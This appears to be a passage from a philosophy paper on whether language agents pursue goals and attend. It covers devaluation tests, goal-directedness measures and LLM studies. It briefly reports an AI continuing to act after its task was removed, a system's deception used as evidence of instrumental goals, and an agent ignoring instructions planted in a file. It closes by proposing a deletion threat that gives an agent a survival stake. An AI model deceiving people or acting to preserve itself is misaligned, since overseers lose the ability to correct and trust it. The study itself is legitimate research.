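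The results described earlier are mixed. Opus usually put the user's request above an instruction in a file, as we would expect if it had ordered priorities, whereas GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually followed both. GPT-5.6-Sol often kept acting after researchers had blanked out its task, which looks more like a collection of separate habits. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They think representationalists, who define beliefs and desires by the role of internal representations, will find it easier to settle, because researchers can examine the inside of a language model much more completely than the inside of a person.

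Butlin's later work, as the slides summarise it, separates having a goal from having a desire. It uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has a state that makes him turn on every radio he finds, although he sees no value in doing so. The state combines with his beliefs to cause action, but it doesn't seem to give him a reason to turn on radios. Butlin concludes that a desire must have a role in practical reasoning and must come from processes that tend to make a system's desires fit together. A language agent with a fixed list of goals fails the second condition even if it pursues them well. Radioman seems to lack something, but he still acts on purpose when he turns on radios, so the example raises the standard for desire more than the standard for agency.

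### Whether agency depends on attention

Bello and Bridewell divide agents by how they control what they do. In the simplest, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, fixed rules or a learned policy determine the response to each input. A deer shows more flexible control. Thirst draws it to a stream and the smell of a bear sends it towards the forest, and what it does depends on which factors get its attention, including its estimate of the distance to safety. Their artificial example of this kind of control is Soar, a program that usually applies one rule at a time. When it can't select one, it pauses to simulate what each would do.

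People can also reason about norms and commit themselves to a choice. Bello and Bridewell imagine a hungry man who has forgotten his wallet and sees a sandwich on a shop counter. Taking it without permission would be stealing, but paying would give him permission, so he could offer to pay later. He has to keep the norm and the possible actions in mind together to reach this solution, and he has to resist grabbing the sandwich to follow through on it. On their account, attention makes both possible by interrupting the link between perceiving and acting.

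Habitual and skilled actions are the obvious objection to requiring attention for agency. A practised typist doesn't attend to each key, and a driver can follow a familiar route while thinking about something else. Bello and Bridewell themselves describe a more extreme case, that of Kenneth Parks, who drove to his in-laws' house and killed his mother-in-law while sleepwalking. A court acquitted him because his actions were involuntary. Bello and Bridewell accept that his ability to drive and find a knife suggests an intelligent agent, though not a morally responsible one. They also say that the simplest artificial systems do not need attention.

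Wu can answer that all these cases involve automatic attention. The typist's fingers respond to particular words, and Parks must have selected the road to steer. If so, habit is no counterexample to the claim that action requires attention, but this kind of attention is part of acting, not an additional ability. It also does not provide the control Bello and Bridewell want, since Parks had this attention and could not stop himself.

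If attention means selection that changes with the task, minimal agency does not require it. DQN had to learn each Atari game separately and lost its ability to play one when engineers trained it on another. Nobody could give it a new goal and see it select different information from the same screen. It still learned to choose moves for what they made possible, so it meets Butlin's standard. Bello and Bridewell's final claim, that there is "no human-level agency without control of attention", is narrower than their title. It is also much more plausible, because a system that cannot keep irrelevant information from guiding its actions will have trouble carrying out any long plan.

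Their standard does refer to consciousness, since one of their six marks of attention is that it helps to make information consciously available. But they hope that an "informational component" of awareness will be enough for accountability, and this component is closer to access consciousness than to experience. We can therefore use their account to make functional attributions without taking a view on whether the system feels anything.

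When Opus ignored the instruction about the kernel because it was "not from the user", it appeared to apply a norm and resist a distraction. It may instead have learned a fixed rule against following instructions in files. To test this, the user could say at the start that they had written the instructions in this file and wanted Opus to follow them. With a fixed rule, Opus would still ignore the instruction about the kernel. If Opus saved the version number, then ignored such instructions in someone else's file, it would be applying the norm to the situation, as Bello and Bridewell require.

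## Tests that separate goal pursuit from optimised behaviour

Does Opus repair the log out of habit or for the sake of the records? Psychologists have long asked this kind of question about animals. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. Both explanations predict the same behaviour while the rat is hungry and the lever works. If the pressing is goal-directed, it depends on the outcome the rat expects and how much the rat currently values that outcome. An experimenter can change either the expectation or the value and see whether the rat still presses.

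### Making the outcome worthless

In outcome devaluation, the experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food less desirable, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing no longer produces food, so the rat can't learn to stop by pressing and getting food it doesn't want. Rats press less in this test after moderate training but often keep pressing after extensive training, according to *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024).

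Artificial systems can differ in the same way. Suppose a system has learned that going left in a maze leads to food and going right leads to water, and has stored a value of 10 for left and 6 for right. The food then becomes worthless, and the system gets no further practice in the maze. If it chooses by its stored values, it still goes left, because nothing has changed the 10. If it recomputes the value of each direction from the outcome, it gets 0 for left and 6 for right, so it goes right. Before the change, both kinds went left every time, and training could have optimised both equally well. DQN stores values, while R-Max, the program that searches forward, recomputes them.

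A system that fails the test may not know what its actions produce, rather than be acting from habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they had been told were worthless. But the patients also knew less than healthy participants about which response earned which outcome, and people who don't know what their action produces have no reason to stop when that outcome loses its value. The experimenter therefore has to check what the system knows as well as what it does. The amount of training isn't a reliable sign of habit either, since five attempts to produce habits in healthy people through very long training failed.

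### Changing what the action does

The other method leaves the outcome's value alone and changes the action's effect on it. In contingency degradation, food at first arrives only if the rat presses, and later arrives just as often if it doesn't. We can write the contingency as:

contingency = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

If food arrives in half of the intervals with a press and in none of the others, the contingency is 0.5. If food then also starts arriving in half of the intervals without a press, the contingency falls to 0. The rat still wants the food, but pressing no longer makes it more likely to arrive.

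Animals usually press less after this change, but they adjust more slowly if their original training was long. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023), Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues reproduced this effect with two neural networks. One network chose the actions, and training penalised it for departing from the other, which had to stay simple. Over long training, the simple network learned the rewarded action, which made it hard for the first network to change its behaviour. Disabling the simple network reduced the effect.

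This is weaker evidence than devaluation if the system keeps learning during the change. A system with stored values would also eventually lose its preference for the lever, because it would learn that not pressing brings just as much reward. To rule this out, the experimenter has to let the system learn about the new effects without practising the action, and then test it.

Such a test is needed because a system can pass the devaluation test without working out where its actions lead. It can store a prediction of the situations that usually follow each action, called a successor representation, and combine this with what those situations are worth now:

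value of an action = Σ (predicted visits to a situation × current value of that situation)

In the full version, later visits count for less. In the maze, the system predicts one visit to the food if it goes left and one visit to the water if it goes right. When the food becomes worthless, going left is worth 1 × 0 = 0 and going right is worth 1 × 6 = 6, so the system goes right, as a planner would.

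Now suppose the food keeps its value of 10. The left path goes through a red room to the food, and the right path goes through a blue room to the water. The experimenter then places the system directly in each room, where it finds that the red room now leads to the water and the blue room to the food. A planner can combine this with what it has learned about the paths, so it goes right. The successor representation still predicts food on the left, because the system has not taken either path since the change.

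| How the system chooses | Food becomes worthless | Rooms swap outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | Right | Left (wrong) |
| Planning with a model | Right | Right |

Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment that used this design with people. Participants learned that one sequence of images ended in $10 and another in $1. They then saw only the second half of each sequence, in which either the payments or the endings had been swapped. Both changes made the previously worse sequence the better choice. People adjusted to both, but adjusted better when the payments were swapped, which suggests that they combine planning with stored predictions.

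A system with a successor representation arguably does pursue a goal, since its choice depends on the outcome it expects and that outcome's current value. When it fails the test with the rooms, its expectation is out of date, as people's sometimes are, so the failure is evidence of inflexible knowledge. Failing to respond to devaluation despite knowing what the action produces is better evidence of habit.

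### Devaluing the missing records

Schulz and Scheuber explain how to run a devaluation test on a language agent. The experimenter trains the agent to earn rewards by responding to cues, then either sets one reward to zero in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome is worthless. The agent gets no feedback during the test. They warn that an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, so its behaviour alone reveals little about the mechanism. A language model's training data also describes how people behave when they stop wanting something. They therefore propose a control in which an identical copy is given a description of the reward training instead of undergoing it. If the copy behaves the same way, the reward training is not needed to explain the result.

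Their standard is stricter than a functional attribution requires, because they want to know whether a machine shares a particular process with people. Opus's commands could depend on whether anyone needs the records even if Opus learned this dependence from text. A bigger problem is that a message calling the records worthless may work as an instruction to stop.

The experimenter could get around this by comparing several messages. While Opus is repairing the log, the user could mention that a colleague has found a complete copy of the missing records. In a control version, the colleague has found a copy of unrelated records. If Opus abandons the repair only when the missing records turn up, it isn't just reacting to an interruption. In another version, the user still needs the records but the recovery tool no longer reads the log. Opus should then leave the log alone and run the tool. The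 database should be a disposable copy, since otherwise Opus might have a good reason to repair the log anyway. Passing all of these tests would be good evidence that Opus was repairing the log to recover the records, whether or not that goal was in any deeper sense its own.

### Describing a system as an agent or a device

Computer scientists have tried to define goal pursuit for systems of any kind. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting what a system does. A device description is a set of rules from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent description gives the system a goal and predicts that it will mostly take the best actions for reaching it. If we start out with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives:

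P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

One test compared two descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, either as an agent pursuing a goal or as a device following simple rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times more probable than the device description. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device description was much more probable. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because its path was even harder to explain with simple rules. Random movement fitted both descriptions badly, with a probability of 0.92 for the device.

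Like the intentional stance, the method can't separate goal pursuit from optimised behaviour. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. This network can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is a short description that predicts its moves. The network would therefore count as an agent, although it may only react in ways that worked in training.

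MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the same idea into a score. They start with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it meets some goal. For every average utility that the system could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. These maximum-entropy policies are what we should expect from systems that pursue the goal with different degrees of success. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better the best of them predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does:

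MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and π′ is one of the maximum-entropy policies. The sum runs over the system's decisions, D is the option it takes given the information it has, and n is the number of options. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right, and can smell which side the cheese is on. The cheese is on each side equally often. With logarithms to base 2, a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, which is the maximum for one choice between two options. If it goes to the cheese nine times out of ten, the score is:

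0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 + 1 ≈ 0.53

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. So does one that always turns right, because it finds the cheese only half the time and the goal doesn't help predict what it will do.

But if the cheese were always on the right, a mouse that always turned right would score 1 bit, the same as one that followed the smell. The score can separate habit from pursuit only if the environment varies enough for them to lead to different choices. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 1 bit, because the cheese's position would predict its choices perfectly, so a high score also requires checking whether the mouse moves toward the cheese or away from it.

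### Adapting to different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, so the method might mistakenly count it as an agent. They propose that an agent would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently and it was aware of this. The rock does not meet this criterion because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

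Their example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right, but it slips in the opposite direction 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. The cheese hasn't moved, but choosing right now gives a chance of only 0.30, so a mouse that understands the ice should choose left to slide right. A mouse that habitually goes right, or even heads towards the smell of cheese, would get this wrong.

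Kenton and colleagues also show how to separate a goal from a means to it. The mouse responds to changes in how it slides only because sliding affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter breaks that connection, so that the mouse's final position affects nothing else, the mouse should stop responding to changes in how it slides but still respond to changes in what gets it the cheese. In the database task, a working log is a means if Opus stops pursuing it once it no longer helps to recover the records.

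A thermostat fails the criterion. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines connecting one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat keeps it running. The thermostat had kept the room warm only because it was connected to a heater.

### The trained system and its training

The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it. Similarly, reinforcement learning in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent. They don't generally count the trained policy as one, because it can't adapt once its weights are fixed. On this view DQN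 with frozen weights isn't an agent, although Butlin counts it as one.

To test what the trained Opus is pursuing, an experimenter must keep its weights the same and change the situation. If engineers instead retrained Opus on a version of the task in which repairs were useless, and it stopped making them, we would learn that training responds to rewards, but not why the present version repairs the log.

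Language models can meet this condition more easily than most trained policies, because they can read about a change or discover it from the results of their commands. Following a fixed rule doesn't by itself rule out goal pursuit. A model with fixed weights follows one very complicated rule from input to output, with news of the change as part of the input, but a planning program's code also stays the same when it receives news that a path has closed. Passing once isn't enough, though, because a fixed rule may cover only the change tested. A thermostat with a switch marked "heater" and "air conditioner" would cope with that particular change and no other. Tests should therefore use many changes that training is unlikely to have covered.

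Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have proved a theorem about systems that choose almost optimally under every local change to their environment. According to Levine, if we know such a system's goal, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to that goal. The closer its choices are to optimal, the more accurate the model.

Suppose a hidden condition determines which of two treatments works, and an experimenter can set how often the condition is present. If the system switches to the treatment for that condition once the condition is present a third of the time, the system must be acting as if that treatment were twice as effective as the other. Repeating this with other changes reveals the rest of the system's model.

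The theorem shows that an observer can recover such a model from the system's choices, not that the system contains one. It also assumes that the observer knows the system's goal. A system that considered the treatments equally effective, but valued curing patients with the condition twice as much as curing patients without it, would switch at the same point. As Levine notes, without further assumptions the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and world model.

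### Results on language models

An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability to do it or may not be using the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by defining goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities in pursuit of a goal. They measured the relevant abilities in simpler tests, used the results to predict how well the model should do on a larger task, and compared the prediction with its actual performance. If a model's abilities should let it succeed 80% of the time and it succeeds only 40%, lack of ability alone can't explain the shortfall.

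"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" compared models' performance on four main tasks with the performance predicted from their abilities on the separate steps. It tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It is also debatable whether a shortfall means unwillingness, because a model might do each step well on its own but struggle to keep track of several at once, which would be a further limit on its ability. The comparison is still fairer than judging a model's goals by its success alone.

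*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) combined tests of behaviour with measurements of internal states. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, moved through grids towards a goal square. It could see the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open spaces to mazes. On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Accuracy was 100% in open grids and 66.6% in mazes.

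Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance. A model that had only learned to favour one direction would have done worse after some of these changes.

In a more revealing test, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model fetched the key it needed every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. We would expect this drop from 100% to 17% if the model usually fetched the key to reach the goal. The model's weights did not change, so the drop is evidence of the kind of adaptation that Kenton's criterion requires.

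The remaining 17% looks more like habit. In the grids without a door, 75% of the model's bad moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually matter in games, and did not always suppress this association when the key was useless.

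They also trained a probe to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. It was right about 70% of the time, and its estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average. Walls were harder to recover. They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map decoded by the probe. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

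Some of this agreement could be due to chance. In an open space, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so a random mistake has a fair chance of matching a slightly different map. The match was highest, at 88.4%, in grids with few walls, and fell to 37.4% in mazes. Comparing the model's mistakes with randomly chosen ones would show how much of the agreement the map explains.

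The activations also contained information about future moves. After the model had reasoned about a grid, a decoder could predict its next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The decoder predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases from activations recorded before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the activations contained some information about the route in advance, but the decoder could not reliably recover a detailed plan.

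It is less clear whether the model used the map. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once. Replacing the activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probe had found the map, had no effect. The evidence for goal pursuit in this model therefore comes mainly from how its behaviour changed when the key became useless, and the probes show only that relevant information was present.

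### Whether goals depend on the observer

Orseau and colleagues call the probability they calculate subjective, because it depends on which goals and rules the observer considers and how likely each seemed beforehand. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They say such a measure describes how well a formal model fits a system and cannot reveal an underlying property of it.

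Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples involve goals that a system can't affect. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so an observer can't tell a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering. If a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns, it might seem to be pursuing the black hole. MacDermott's measure gives a score of zero when the system can't affect the utility, though Rajcic and Søgaard think the black hole example could still be a problem for the measure, depending on how one models the mouse's choices. But these cases show only that some situations are uninformative. To test whether the mouse is after cheese, an experimenter can put some in the maze and move it around.

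Their point about precision is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. Each of these goals can be made more specific without end, and no experiment can rule out every alternative. The same is true of people, yet we can still find out that someone went to a shop for milk rather than bread. Devaluation can distinguish any two candidate goals that would lead to different behaviour in some situation. The claim that Opus wants the records recovered should be read only as distinguishing that goal from wanting a working log, not as stating exactly what would satisfy it.

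Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes before applying any test. These choices, which they regard as arbitrary, include where to draw the boundary between the system and its environment and which variables to include in a causal description. The choice of boundary changes the result for the thermostat, which fails Kenton's criterion alone but passes together with its designers.

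An answer can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, but people who choose the same frame will agree on it. Once we have decided that the system is Opus with its scaffolding, that its weights stay fixed and that only the message about the records changes, observers will also agree on whether the repair stops. The choice of frame need not be arbitrary. Someone supervising a running agent needs to know how it will respond to new information, so a frame that includes months of retraining wouldn't suit that purpose.

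Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculations become intractable when several agents interact. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation needed to find the best strategies grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious problem for measures that compare a system with optimal behaviour, but less so for devaluation, which compares the system with itself before and after the outcome loses its value.

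Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside a system brings difficulties of its own. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The result is weak evidence about language agents, because the small networks only sorted points into groups and did not pursue anything. The classifier was also given only weights, whereas Arghal's probe could recover the approximate position of the goal from activations.

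They do accept that attributing goals can be a useful heuristic if researchers state their assumptions and use the method only where it fits. They also cite a study of mice in which brain cells tracked the animals' progress through a task instead of representing the goal. If an agent could work the same way, Opus could have been trying to recover the records even if researchers found no representation of the recovered records inside it.

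## Whether genuine attention and agency require needs of one's own

Suppose Opus passes these tests and abandons the repair as soon as a colleague turns up with the missing records. We could then say that it had been repairing the log to recover those records. But only the user needs them, perhaps to bill customers. Some philosophers think this matters a great deal, because they hold that real attention and agency serve needs of one's own.

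### Attention in the service of needs

Montemayor defines attention as the capacity to pick out salient information and inhibit the rest. Few would dispute that, but he adds that attention tracks what is relevant to the agent's needs. An agent's needs are the conditions it must meet and the problems it must solve to stay well and develop its abilities. Some needs are biological, such as food, and others are emotional. Animals also have representational needs, because they must represent their surroundings accurately to find food or shelter. Rational needs concern giving other agents reasons for one's actions, as consistently as possible.

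Needs give rise to motivations, and motivations direct attention. Montemayor counts an agent as an epistemic agent if its attention reliably leads it to satisfy its needs through its own skill rather than luck. It doesn't have to feel anything, so a machine could in principle qualify. Drivers, for example, are responsible for the many unconscious routines of attention they use on the road, because those routines belong to a larger plan to get somewhere. Montemayor ties moral agency, however, to emotion and so probably to experience. In the 3:16 AM interview *Hard Problems and Then Some*, he says he is "deeply skeptical" that AIs will ever count as moral agents, though there might be a case for protecting them for their epistemic value alone.

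Needs also explain how an agent chooses its problems. An optimiser works on whatever problem someone gives it, whereas a child has to find out which problems are worth her time. Montemayor thinks choosing problems is as much a part of intelligence as solving them.

Experiments on human attention can't show whether Montemayor is right to require needs, because participants nearly always work on tasks the experimenter sets. They may have to name the ink colour of the word RED, for example, which nobody needs to know. Montemayor could answer that participants do the task to meet a need of their own, such as money or curiosity. But that need explains why they are in the laboratory, not what they select there. A volunteer who hears different speech in each ear will repeat whichever one the experimenter chooses, for the same fee. Her attention changes while her need stays the same, which suggests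 that the need is not part of what makes her selection attention. This leaves open whether something with no needs at all could follow the instructions as she does.

### Two systems with the same results

Montemayor's main distinction borrows two terms from logic, extension and intension. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" have the same extension because they pick out roughly the same animals, but they have different intensions because they mean different things. Montemayor calls a system's intelligence extensionally equivalent to a person's if its results are at least as reliable and accurate. The intelligence is also intensionally equivalent if the system gets those results the way a person does, by attending to what its own needs motivate it to attend to.

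One of Montemayor's examples, taken from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, is a Google search for when the first bridge was built. The top result described the first iron bridge, from 1779, and so was wrong by thousands of years. Suppose two later systems both answer this question correctly and do equally well on a thousand others about the history of engineering. One is trying to find out how early people crossed rivers, because it needs to know this before it can continue its other inquiries, and it passes over the iron bridge because a bridge from 1779 doesn't help. The other has no inquiries, and passes over the iron bridge because engineers trained it until its answers matched the ones people approved of. Montemayor would say that only the first system attends to anything, and that the second is an extensional equivalent, which produces the same answers but whose output means something only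 to the people who read it.

He also says that if Google had got the date right, it would have been by accident. This can't be true of the trained system in the example, because it couldn't get a thousand answers right by luck. If an experimenter changed "first" to "longest" and the answer changed accordingly, we would also know that the word had guided the answer. The trained system can therefore be reliable and sensitive to its task, and lacks only a use of its own for the answer.

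Extensional equivalence is therefore different from merely optimised behaviour. A language agent might pass every devaluation test, and so pursue a goal, but still be only extensionally equivalent because the goal was someone else's. In 2023, Montemayor suggested that all existing AI was at best extensionally equivalent. He discussed GPT-3, now several generations old, and emphasised the mistakes such systems made. Current models answer far better, but this would not change his conclusion, because answering without mistakes would not give a model needs.

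### What could tell them apart

Two systems that have given the same answers to every question so far may still behave differently in a new situation. Montemayor says we can measure how well an agent's abilities work together, as well as how reliable they are. A machine that fetches coffee as fast as possible may be very reliable and still crash into the coffee shop, because nothing connects the errand with more important matters. An experimenter could give each system a task, let something more important come up that the instructions don't mention, and see which system notices. This test would expose a crude optimiser but not a well-trained one, since engineers can also reward a system for noticing such things.

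We could also leave both systems alone. A system with inquiries of its own should continue them when nobody has asked it anything, whereas the database agent does nothing until it receives a request. But engineers could train an agent to explore when idle, for instance by rewarding it for finding things it had failed to predict.

A better test would change the need, as psychologists do when they feed a rat before letting it use the lever again. If someone gave the inquiring system a complete history of river crossings, it should stop investigating early bridges and turn to whatever it needed to know next, while the other system should go on answering as before. A positive result would show that a state of the system sets its priorities across many tasks, which is much of what Montemayor means by motivation.

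Engineers could build in a variable that rises when a system's picture of the past has gaps and drives it to search until they are filled. The search alone would not show that the need was the system's own. If Montemayor accepted the variable as a need, his distinction between real and simulated needs would yield a test that machines could pass. If he called it a simulation because engineers had put it there, no evidence about how the system now works could count in its favour, and the distinction would only restate his requirement that a system have needs of its own. His remarks support both readings. He objects that the motivations of present systems come entirely from us, but he also says that a machine's need for maintenance could play the role that biological needs play in animals. To turn the distinction into a test, he has to say what makes a need one's own.

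### Agents that produce themselves

Enactivists have an answer to this. They think that minds arise from the activity by which living things keep themselves going, so a need is one's own if one's continued existence depends on meeting it. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply this idea to language models, using three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009:

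- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** this process determines what is good or bad for the system.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system itself is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and it adjusts them to suit those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes its parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is good for it and some other chemicals are bad for it because of how they affect this process, whatever anyone thinks of them. It changes its own situation by swimming to where there is more sugar. The last condition is necessary because what happens can serve someone's needs without that person acting, as when a nurse looks after a hospital patient.

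People also do many things that have nothing to do with staying alive. Barandiaran and Almendros explain these by a second kind of self-maintenance, in which habits sustain one another and together make up a person's identity. Their example is a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right because writing well is part of who she takes herself to be as a philosopher.

In a related account of attention, *Attention is all they need*, González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2024) criticise the common idea that digital devices overwhelm us simply because they contain so much information. They point out that the internet contains no more information for someone who can't use it than a jungle does for someone who can't find their way through it. Relevance depends on how the agent is organised. This is a good objection to theories that treat information as a quantity in the environment.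 But an agent's organisation includes its skills and current task as well as its needs, and a language agent has skills and a task. The remark about the log is relevant to Opus in its present task, and would not be relevant to a program that couldn't read.

According to Barandiaran and Almendros, ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and only partly meets the third. It depends on people to maintain it, and it is unclear which thing the individual would be. The hardware runs the same way whatever it is processing, and the transformer is a set of operations applied blindly to each input. ChatGPT risks nothing when it fails, and the loss function that shaped it came from outside. It responds to prompts instead of starting anything. Memory, planning and tools make a language model more of a source of its own behaviour, because its outputs then affect its later inputs. Barandiaran and Almendros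 compare the bare model with the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains some agency by leaving himself notes. They still deny that these additions make the model an agent, because it has no identity or norms of its own for them to serve.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They say that ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless someone asks, but coding agents now run tests and revise their work when the tests fail. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the more careful claim that language models cannot evaluate their outputs without external signals. A failed test is such a signal, but animals rely on external signals too, such as the bitter taste of a berry. The difference has to lie in why the signal is bad. The bitter taste is bad because the berry may poison the animal, while the failed test is bad because somebody wanted the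 program to work.

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that it is difficult to deny that language models are agents if the mind is defined by how it processes information. They reject theories that define it this way and propose a different standard, which they call autonomous agency. Their argument therefore doesn't refute the claim that Opus has minimal agency, which requires only that it learned to produce outputs for their effects, but it does clarify the objection that Opus has no needs of its own.

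### Whether machine goals are borrowed

According to Keshet, a thermometer's reading has only the meaning people give it. This suggests a similar complaint about machines, that their goals are goals only because people have them. Employees also take their goals from others, but an employee who files someone else's tax return has a goal of her own, which is to earn a wage she needs. The critics can say that Opus had no such need or goal behind its repair.

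One way to answer them is to appeal to learning. Butlin holds that a system's history can set a standard of success for it, as natural selection does for the heart. If so, a system that has learned to do something because of its effects has a standard of its own, unlike the thermometer.

This answers the objection that a machine's goals exist only in the user's interpretation. It doesn't show that the machine needs anything, because a heart also has a function, which serves the animal, but has no needs separate from the animal's. Enactivists would add that engineers chose the rewards. Two enactivists, Barandiaran and Almendros, also say that a language model is not the product of its own activity, and that its activity does not even directly affect it. Reinforcement learning weakens this claim, because the model's own outputs determine which of its dispositions grow stronger, much as practice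 strengthens a habit. This stops once the weights are fixed, so an agent that repairs logs all day does not become more disposed to repair them, except through notes it may leave for itself.

Machines can also acquire goals that nobody gave them. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats one system's deception as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help the system reach a programmed goal. Critics can reply that an instrumental goal still serves the original one. That reply is harder to make about the agent Hubinger and colleagues imagined, which learned to seek red things when its designers wanted it to seek doors. The agent could not have borrowed that goal from its designers, because they never had it. But an unintended goal is not necessarily a need, and this agent would be no worse off if it never reached anything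 red.

A different reply is that our own goals came from somewhere too. Evolution made us hungry and fond of our children, and our upbringing gave us much of the rest, but we don't think of these goals as borrowed. Engineers, unlike evolution, instill goals for purposes of their own, but so did the shepherds who bred sheepdogs to herd, and the urge to herd still belongs to the dog. A goal's origin therefore can't disqualify it from being one's own. An animal's own goals also don't all help to keep it alive, since a parent may run into a burning house to save a child.

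The sheepdog's urge to herd is its own partly because the dog takes it everywhere. The dog herds children and ducks when there are no sheep, and the urge competes with hunger and tiredness. People can go further and reject a goal they were brought up with because it conflicts with their other goals. By this standard, recovering the records is a poor candidate for a goal of Opus's own, since it lasts only until the task ends and the next user supplies another. A disposition to put the user's request above instructions in files is a better candidate. It came from training, but Opus brings it to every task, and it could conflict with other dispositions. The evidence so far is mixed on whether a language model's dispositions are stable enough to count as its own.

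Montemayor has another reason not to call a machine that serves us an agent. He thinks genuine intelligence requires autonomy, so a completely subservient machine could not be genuinely intelligent. Stuart Russell proposes machines whose actions achieve our objectives instead of their own, and Montemayor thinks such machines would be mere automation. But he allows that some dependence is compatible with intelligence. A devoted nurse can spend her working life on other people's objectives while deciding for herself how to meet them, so obedience is evidence against agency only if the system could not do anything else.

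### Giving a machine something to lose

If Opus lacks a stake in the outcome, engineers could try to give it one. Suppose they gave a database agent a balance of credits. Every command costs credits, every finished job earns some, and the software permanently deletes the agent if its balance falls below zero. A thorough repair costs 60 credits and earns 80 when it is finished. A quick partial recovery costs 10 and earns 25. If the agent starts with 100 credits, the thorough repair leaves it with 120 and the quick recovery leaves it with 115. If it starts with 50, the thorough repair would get it deleted before it earned the 80 credits.

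An agent that regulated its credits should therefore choose the thorough repair when it has 100 credits and the quick one when it has 50, even if the user's request is the same. When its credits are low, it should also pay more attention to a remark about a recovery tool that uses fewer credits, much as a bee notices different things about flowers when a spider is nearby. An experimenter could test for this.

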